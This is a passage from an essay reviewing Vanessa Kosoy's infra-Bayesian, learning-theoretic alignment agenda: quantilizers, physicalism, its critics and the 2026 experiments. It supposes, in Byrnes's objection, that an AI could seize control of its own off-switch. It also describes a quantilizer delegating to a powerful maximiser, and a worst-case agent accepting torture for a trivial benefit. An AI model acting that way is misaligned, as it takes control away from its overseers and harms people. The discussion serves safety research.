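The overfitting puzzle concerns models that learn from a fixed source of examples, whereas Kosoy's theorems concern the regret of agents that act in worlds that none of their hypotheses fully describes. The success of neural networks doesn't contradict these theorems. The λ/n formula also assumes realizability in the form given above, an assumption that Kosoy and Appel set out to weaken.

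The worry about loose bounds does apply to Kosoy's work. She wants a counterpart of VC dimension for reinforcement learning, and such a measure could be just as uninformative about realistic agents. She also hopes for bounds that depend on how simple the true hypothesis is, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by typing a secret string of n bits. The game, including the password, takes only slightly more than n bits to describe, but the agent may need about 2^n attempts, or roughly a million for 20 bits. No bound that grows slowly with the length of the description can hold for this game. She proposes separating random information, like the password, from structure that an agent could learn more efficiently.

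The two theories come closest on why a learner favours some hypotheses over others. Kosoy is looking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world, and lets the agent plan in reasonable time. She thinks deep learning algorithms such as transformers may already use such a prior, in which case a theory of deep learning would be another way to find it. She mentions singular learning theory here, in a parenthesis, as "another interesting approach". She doesn't prioritise deep learning theory because academics already give it a lot of attention and a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

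A reader who reviewed the post credited Kosoy with pointing out possible "cross-fertilisation" between the two theories. This reads a lot into a parenthetical remark, but the reader's own suggestion is sensible. If λ measures which functions are simple for a network, it might help describe the prior she wants.

Gietelink Oldenziel hasn't said whether his criticism extends to Kosoy. In the same comment to Gillen, he immediately recommends work by Appel, which suggests he doesn't count infra-Bayesianism as part of the theory he considers flawed.

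### Agents that choose to stay moderate

The work he recommended concerns quantilizers, the agents mentioned earlier that choose at random from their best options. A q-quantilizer uses the top fraction q of a reference distribution over actions, such as what a person might do. This limits the damage if its utility function contains errors. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, so for any cost c that is never negative,

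E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_reference[c].

With q = 0.1, the expected cost can be at most ten times what it was for the person.

The usual objection to quantilizers is that a clever one would rewrite itself. With an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal, so the agent does better by dropping the randomness and taking the best action. Gietelink Oldenziel defended reflectively stable quantilizers by citing forthcoming work, almost certainly Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), which came out a few months after Gillen's post.

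Appel takes the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism and swaps the roles of probability and utility. A credal set leaves the probabilities open, while an infrafunction leaves the utilities open: it corresponds to a set of utility functions, and the agent judges each plan by the worst of them. To get a quantilizer, the set has to contain every utility function V whose average distance from the apparent one, U, is at most ε under the reference distribution ν. The worst case puts all the error on the actions whose probability the agent has raised the most, so a plan μ has the value

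E_μ[U] − ε · max over a of μ(a)/ν(a).

Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of ten actions, whose apparent utilities are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and ε is 0.05.

| Plan | Apparent utility | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the best action | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Choose among the top two | 0.95 | 0.700 |
| Choose among the top three | 0.90 | 0.733 |
| Choose among the top four | 0.85 | 0.725 |
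| Choose among all ten | 0.55 | 0.500 |

An agent that trusts U would stop quantilizing to raise its score from 0.90 to 1. An agent with the infrafunction would keep quantilizing, because it would expect stopping to lower its guaranteed score from 0.733 to 0.5. Other ways of measuring the distance between U and V produce agents between quantilizers and maximisers.

Appel also proves a version for agents that learn over time. With the right update rule, the agent never expects to do better by adopting a different infrafunction. As with Ellsberg's urn, the rule has to depend on how the agent would have fared in branches that didn't happen.

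A commenter on Appel's post objected that most of the difficulty is hidden in ε. People sometimes delegate, so one of the ten actions might be to build a powerful maximiser to do the job. If that action looks best, the quantilizer takes it a third of the time. If its true utility is −5, the error on that action is 6, and the average error is at least 0.6. The assumption that ε was 0.05 would then be false, and the guarantee would not apply. The theorem is therefore useful only once someone has established that the reference distribution is safe. Gietelink Oldenziel claimed only that quantilizers can be stable, and Appel's result supports that.

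### Conferences and a course

In an early comment, Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train" and was puzzled that so little of this work happened outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of it began. He has since helped organise several meetings that bring in other kinds of theory.

The largest is ILIAD. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Announcing ILIAD* (2024) calls the theme "ecumenical" and lists Kosoy among 11 confirmed speakers. The five tracks were singular learning theory, agent foundations, computational mechanics (which studies the structure a system needs in order to predict a process), causal models of agents' incentives, and how everything fits together. None was devoted to the learning-theoretic agenda. It fit best under agent foundations, but that track's description lists economics, decision theory, Bayesian epistemology,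 logic and game theory, and not learning theory. Participants could also propose their own sessions, so the tracks didn't limit what anyone could present.

He also helps to run smaller meetings at Carnegie Mellon University. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists 17 possible topics, including "Infra-Bayesian learning theory" and reflective stability. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) lists six, one of which is simply "Learning Theory".

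| Meeting | Dates | Expected attendance | Closest match to Kosoy's work in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August – 3 September 2024 | Over 100 | Kosoy as a speaker |
| Carnegie Mellon 2025 | 3–7 March 2025 | 30–40 | Infra-Bayesian learning theory |
| ILIAD 2025 | 25–29 August 2025 | Over 100 | Agent foundations |
| Carnegie Mellon 2026 | 2–6 March 2026 | About 35 | Learning theory |
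| ILIAD 2026 | 3–7 August 2026 | 150–200 | Agent foundations |

Neither *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) nor *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) mentions Kosoy or infra-Bayesianism, and both list singular learning theory first among their topics. Both are short advertisements, and the 2025 one names only six attendees. They show that the organisers regard her subject as part of the field, but an invitation to speak doesn't show whether Gietelink Oldenziel thinks she is right.

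His own posts are a better guide to where his effort goes. *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel* lists 20 from March 2023 to April 2025. Eight concern singular learning theory, Timaeus or the related study of how networks develop during training, and none of the 20 has a title about Kosoy's programme.

In the 2023 dialogue, Gietelink Oldenziel also said that Euclid's geometry has almost no practical use, but that it showed thinkers such as Descartes and Newton what progress by proof could look like. He wanted a course on agent foundations to do something similar for academics by showing them that the subject has intellectual substance. Infra-Bayesianism seems a good candidate for such a course because much of it consists of definitions and theorems.

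Iliad, the organisation behind the conferences, now runs a four-week course for people with a strong mathematical background. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* (2026) lists 20 one-day modules for the April session, which had 16 students. One module is on singular learning theory, but infra-Bayesianism doesn't appear in any module's title. The agent foundations module covers logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements), updateless decision theory and the problem of an agent trusting its successors.

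Students do reach the problem Kosoy starts from. On the day about ideal agents, they prove that AIXI's predictions converge on the true environment, a result that relies on realizability. The published outline next covers the axioms behind utility functions and doesn't list infra-Bayesianism as a way to relax that assumption. On another day, students learn the same complaint about classical learning theory that Gietelink Oldenziel made to Gillen. They also explore whether neural networks succeed for reasons similar to those that make AIXI's prediction method work, an idea close to Kosoy's conjecture about transformers.

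About 20 people contributed to the April materials, so the choice of topics isn't his personal ranking. Iliad hopes to start new "research bets" modelled on Timaeus and Simplex, a phrase similar to the venture-capital language he used in 2023. Timaeus applies singular learning theory to trained neural networks, and Simplex applies computational mechanics to them. Kosoy has deliberately given that kind of work a lower priority.

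## How good the prospects are: his view, Kosoy's case and the critics

Gietelink Oldenziel came close to judging infra-Bayesianism in May 2024, in a short exchange with the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa. Kwa complained that the participants in the dialogue on agent foundations discussed grants and mentoring without looking at any technical problems. He wanted a conversation about which problems matter most and which techniques have made progress on them. For example, he asked whether infra-Bayes or any of several other approaches has "a good success to complexity ratio", and guessed that probably none do.

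Gietelink Oldenziel replied, "You may be positively surprised to know I agree with you", and said he was open to such a dialogue. He may have agreed only that people should talk about technical problems, and not with Kwa's guess about infra-Bayesianism. That guess was one line in a long comment and ended in a question mark, and the rest of his reply is about LessWrong's dialogue feature, which the participants had found wasn't quite worth the effort. No clearer verdict from him on the agenda's prospects has turned up.

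In spring 2025, a LessWrong commenter argued that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with large language models would probably be a modest change to how developers train them, to make them more cautious in unfamiliar situations. The commenter also argued that few of the theorems would carry over. Gietelink Oldenziel tagged Kosoy, and she answered.

### Theory first

Kosoy doesn't consider safer language-model agents a viable route to aligned AI. She said that researchers need to complete the theory of agents before they can be confident about which route is best. The commenter doubted that anyone could complete such a theory. She explained that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, because it exists and engineers can use it to build communication systems. She conceded that "create" would have been a better word.

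Kosoy declined to speculate in public about how to build infra-Bayesian ideas into existing systems because she thought the information could be dangerous. Gietelink Oldenziel has also written that theoretical insight into agency has a real chance of making AI more capable. The caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge one of the main ways the theory might be useful.

Kosoy's best guess at a route to aligned AI is a design called Physicalist Superimitation, formerly PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). The AI would look for agents whose choices led to its own existence, work out which of them is its user, infer from the user's behaviour what the user wants, and pursue that. To do this, it needs a method for recognising agents in the physical world, including agents it can't observe directly. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy and Appel's attempt at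 such a method.

### Which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel published this theory in late 2021, according to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An ordinary learning agent describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations, which can make strange ideas look simple. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of an agent that suspects a constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. An agent that describes the world in pixels can state this idea briefly, but a physicalist agent would find it very improbable, because picking out that camera in the language of fundamental physics would take an enormous description.

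A physicalist hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the results of computations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define a "bridge transform" that takes such a hypothesis and determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. If someone has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the physical facts are compatible with only one answer, so the computation has run. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, the computation hasn't run. The agent's utility depends on which computations run, and this includes people, assuming that a mind is a computation.

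The original transform could lead an agent to choose torture for a trivial benefit, because it always left open the possibility that every computation was already running somewhere, and an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case. David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics and studied the theory for about three months with Kosoy as his mentor, gave an example in 2023. Suppose an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them. The torture counts as −100 and the ice cream as 1, and a second copy of the same experience adds nothing. If the agent refuses, the worst case is that an identical torture is already happening somewhere and the experience of eating the ice cream isn't, for a total of −100. If it accepts, the worst case is −99, so it accepts.

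The agent behaves as if nothing had negative value, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Matolcsi therefore considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a failed framework. He argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem if extra copies of an experience matter less than the first. Kosoy replied that the problem arises only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. She has also suggested that such an agent might cause little suffering in practice, because in a finite universe suffering takes up room that happiness could have filled. Matolcsi answered that the agent would still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if that helped it spread through the universe slightly faster. Kosoy has called the principle's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

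Ogren removes the principle in a post that credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. A new "conservative" transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running. This allows hypotheses in which the torture isn't happening anywhere. Refusing is then worth 0 and accepting is worth −99, so the agent refuses.

The new transform lacks a useful property of the old one, under which extra knowledge could only remove possibilities. Suppose there is one possible physical state and one computation, whose answer is either 1 or 2. Under the new transform, an agent with no knowledge is certain that the universe isn't running the computation. If the agent knows that the answer is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the computation, because the theory doesn't allow an agent to know an answer that nothing has computed. The extra knowledge has added a possibility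 that the ignorant agent had ruled out. It's unclear how much this matters, but Kosoy had defended the old approach partly because of how its hypotheses behaved as an agent refined its picture of the world, which she conjectured was important for learning.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap. As of April 2025, nobody had settled on a definition of regret for physicalist agents under which they could learn, and there were no regret bounds. Physicalist Superimitation therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that is supposed to distinguish Kosoy's approach.

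Matolcsi also raised an objection that changing the transform could not resolve. He doesn't want any AI to work out people's values and then maximise them, because it might discover something about the universe that no one had anticipated. He would prefer it to report the discovery and let people decide. Kosoy replied that she isn't calling for anyone to build such an AI now, only pointing out research directions that might eventually justify enough confidence to build one.

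### Whether the results justify the difficulty

Kwa's question about success and complexity was close to Matolcsi's main complaint a year earlier. Matolcsi had expected the long posts to contain solutions, but he found mostly definitions and conjectures, and very few theorems about infra-Bayesian agents that weren't also true of AIXI. He struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy examples in the physicalist theory. He reported that Kosoy said only three people fully understood the original posts. He didn't blame her for the lack of results, since only two people had worked on hard problems for a few years, but he advised newcomers to attempt the problems themselves before reading her work.

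Kosoy objected that it was unfair to say the physicalist theory had produced no results, because the original article contains theorems. Matolcsi partly conceded this but distinguished between results about a theory's own objects and results that matter outside it. Infra-Bayesianism has at least one result of the second kind. In repeated games similar to Newcomb's problem, a standard reinforcement learning agent can fail to reach the best possible reward. Kosoy says an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it, provided the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. Matolcsi praised the theory's handling of such problems, though he doubted their importance.

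His deeper doubt was whether we can learn much about real agents by studying ideal ones. He expects the first dangerous AI to be about as close to an ideal agent as Napoleon was. Understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decisions wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements.

Kosoy guesses that real systems will resemble the ideal closely enough for the theory to be useful. In an earlier discussion, she made the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must eventually achieve low regret relative to some natural prior. She included deep learning in this, though no one can yet describe the prior. If she is right, the theory could apply to neural networks even though their code contains no list of hypotheses. But until someone identifies the prior, the claim yields few testable predictions.

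The LessWrong reader who wrote about "cross-fertilisation" with singular learning theory considers Kosoy's agenda underrated. This reader says that many people talk about automating alignment research but few think hard about what the automated researchers should do, and suggests having them work on Kosoy's problems. Another reader replied that AI's future abilities would suit her agenda surprisingly well, but that this kind of theoretical work was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research.

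### Starting from guarantees

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected in 2021 to Kosoy's starting point. Kosoy picks a property that would make an AI safe and looks for algorithms that provably have it, whereas many safety researchers pick a type of algorithm, ask how it could go wrong and look for a fix.

One of her candidates is the Hippocratic principle, the principle that an AI shouldn't make things worse than if its user had carried on alone, judged by the user's beliefs. In the design Byrnes examined, the user and the AI share a keyboard. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how each action affects the user's later estimate of success. Before taking over for an hour, it might randomly sample five things the user could plausibly do and choose the most promising. If the user alone had at most a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the AI's choice has at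 most about a 5% chance, assuming its model of the user is accurate. It takes over only if it calculates that the likely improvement outweighs the added risk.

Byrnes argued that the AI must come up with new ideas before the user does if it is to predict outcomes better than the user can. He thinks this requires a system that tries out thoughts and learns which ones are rewarding. Such a system might plan to seize control of its own off-switch to keep learning. A proof that it predicts accurately would have to rule this out explicitly, but Kosoy's regret bounds look like ordinary learning theory and don't cover it. He suspected that her approach had passed over the hard part of the problem.

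Kosoy answered with her comparison to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack without listing them. In her framework, an AI with hidden goals appears as a harmful hypothesis in the prior. She agreed that a capable AI has to choose its own thoughts and said she was trying to formalise this. Her answer explains why a proof needn't name every danger, but it doesn't settle Byrnes's question of whether her assumptions would still hold for an AI that directs its own learning. She hasn't yet produced a theorem that covers such an AI.

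### The 2026 experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems in which one choice doesn't change the situation for the next. They first confirmed that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when it has no Knightian uncertainty.

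They then gave it two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, and an adversary may choose them. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than an agent that knew the true probabilities, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less. However, the Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen arm 2.

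In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other, the agent takes only the second box when the predictor is more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it is less accurate. This is optimal, but the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

The most informative test involved traps. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky, while each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that it is.

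| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk, but no better than one that is right about it. When nearly every world is safe, its caution leads to high regret. The regret figures imply runs of 100 pulls, and each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse arm about 99 times out of 100.

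The figures also imply that the trap goes off on about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays better and maximises its immediate expected reward would therefore avoid that arm once it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. The comparison that favours infra-Bayesianism depends on a Bayesian agent that initially puts that chance at 1% when it is really 99%. Aryal and colleagues didn't report results for a Bayesian agent with a prior in between, such as 50%.

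These experiments show that the update rule and the maximin rule can run as code, which is useful for such an abstract theory. They provide little evidence about the theory's main promise, which is good behaviour in a world too complex for the agent to describe. In the trap test, the true world was always one of the agent's hypotheses. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and scaling it up remains an open problem.

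### Predicting sequences

Kosoy's recent work addresses a problem that infra-Bayesianism does not. AIXI measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and no computer can calculate this length in general. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) replaces it with measures of simplicity that lead to fast algorithms.

One of them is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join two earlier pieces of text. Ten rules can produce the first 1,024 symbols of 0101…, with one rule joining 0 and 1 and the other nine each doubling the result. If the smallest such program for a sequence of n symbols has size m, Kosoy's algorithm makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes in predicting each symbol from the ones before it. For highly compressible sequences, this bound can be as low as (log n)², or about 400 for a million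 symbols, ignoring the constant. The algorithm also runs in nearly linear time on such sequences.

This theorem is about an algorithm that computers can run, and it makes progress on Kosoy's search for a practical prior. But it covers only prediction, with no actions or rewards, and it works best when the whole sequence is regular. In the bit world described earlier, where only half of the bits follow a pattern, m is so large that the bound allows a mistake on every symbol. Infra-Bayesianism was meant for that kind of world, but no one has yet combined the two approaches in a single agent. Two sequels, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026), extend the framework to other measures of complexity.

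### What remains in dispute

Matolcsi ended his review by hoping for a follow-up within a year or two. He asked for stronger performance guarantees and a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. Such a version now exists. For someone who shares his doubts about tractability, a regret bound for physicalist agents would be much better evidence than more slot-machine experiments.

The dispute over neural networks is partly about what companies will build. The commenter whom Kosoy answered in 2025 agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency, but didn't expect explicitly Bayesian methods to compete with huge neural networks any time soon. Matolcsi likewise expects opaque training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone has a design they understand. Kosoy's agenda could still be relevant in that case if her conjecture about deep learning is right, because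 the theory would then describe the networks that companies already train.

Time is the hardest constraint. Kosoy said in the same 2025 exchange that no method was likely to noticeably reduce the risk within two years, but that she thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. Around 2022, Gietelink Oldenziel also seemed to think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a long way off. He paid the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo $1,000, in return for $1,100 plus inflation if there is no AGI by mid-2030. Purely as an investment, the deal makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of AGI by then below about 9%.

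He seems to have changed his mind since. According to a 2026 LessWrong post, apparently his, AI may already be improving itself, and superintelligence could arrive by Christmas of that year if companies keep racing. On that schedule, a theory that needs another decade of human work would come too late. It could still matter if AI systems did most of the remaining mathematics, or if the forecast were wrong.
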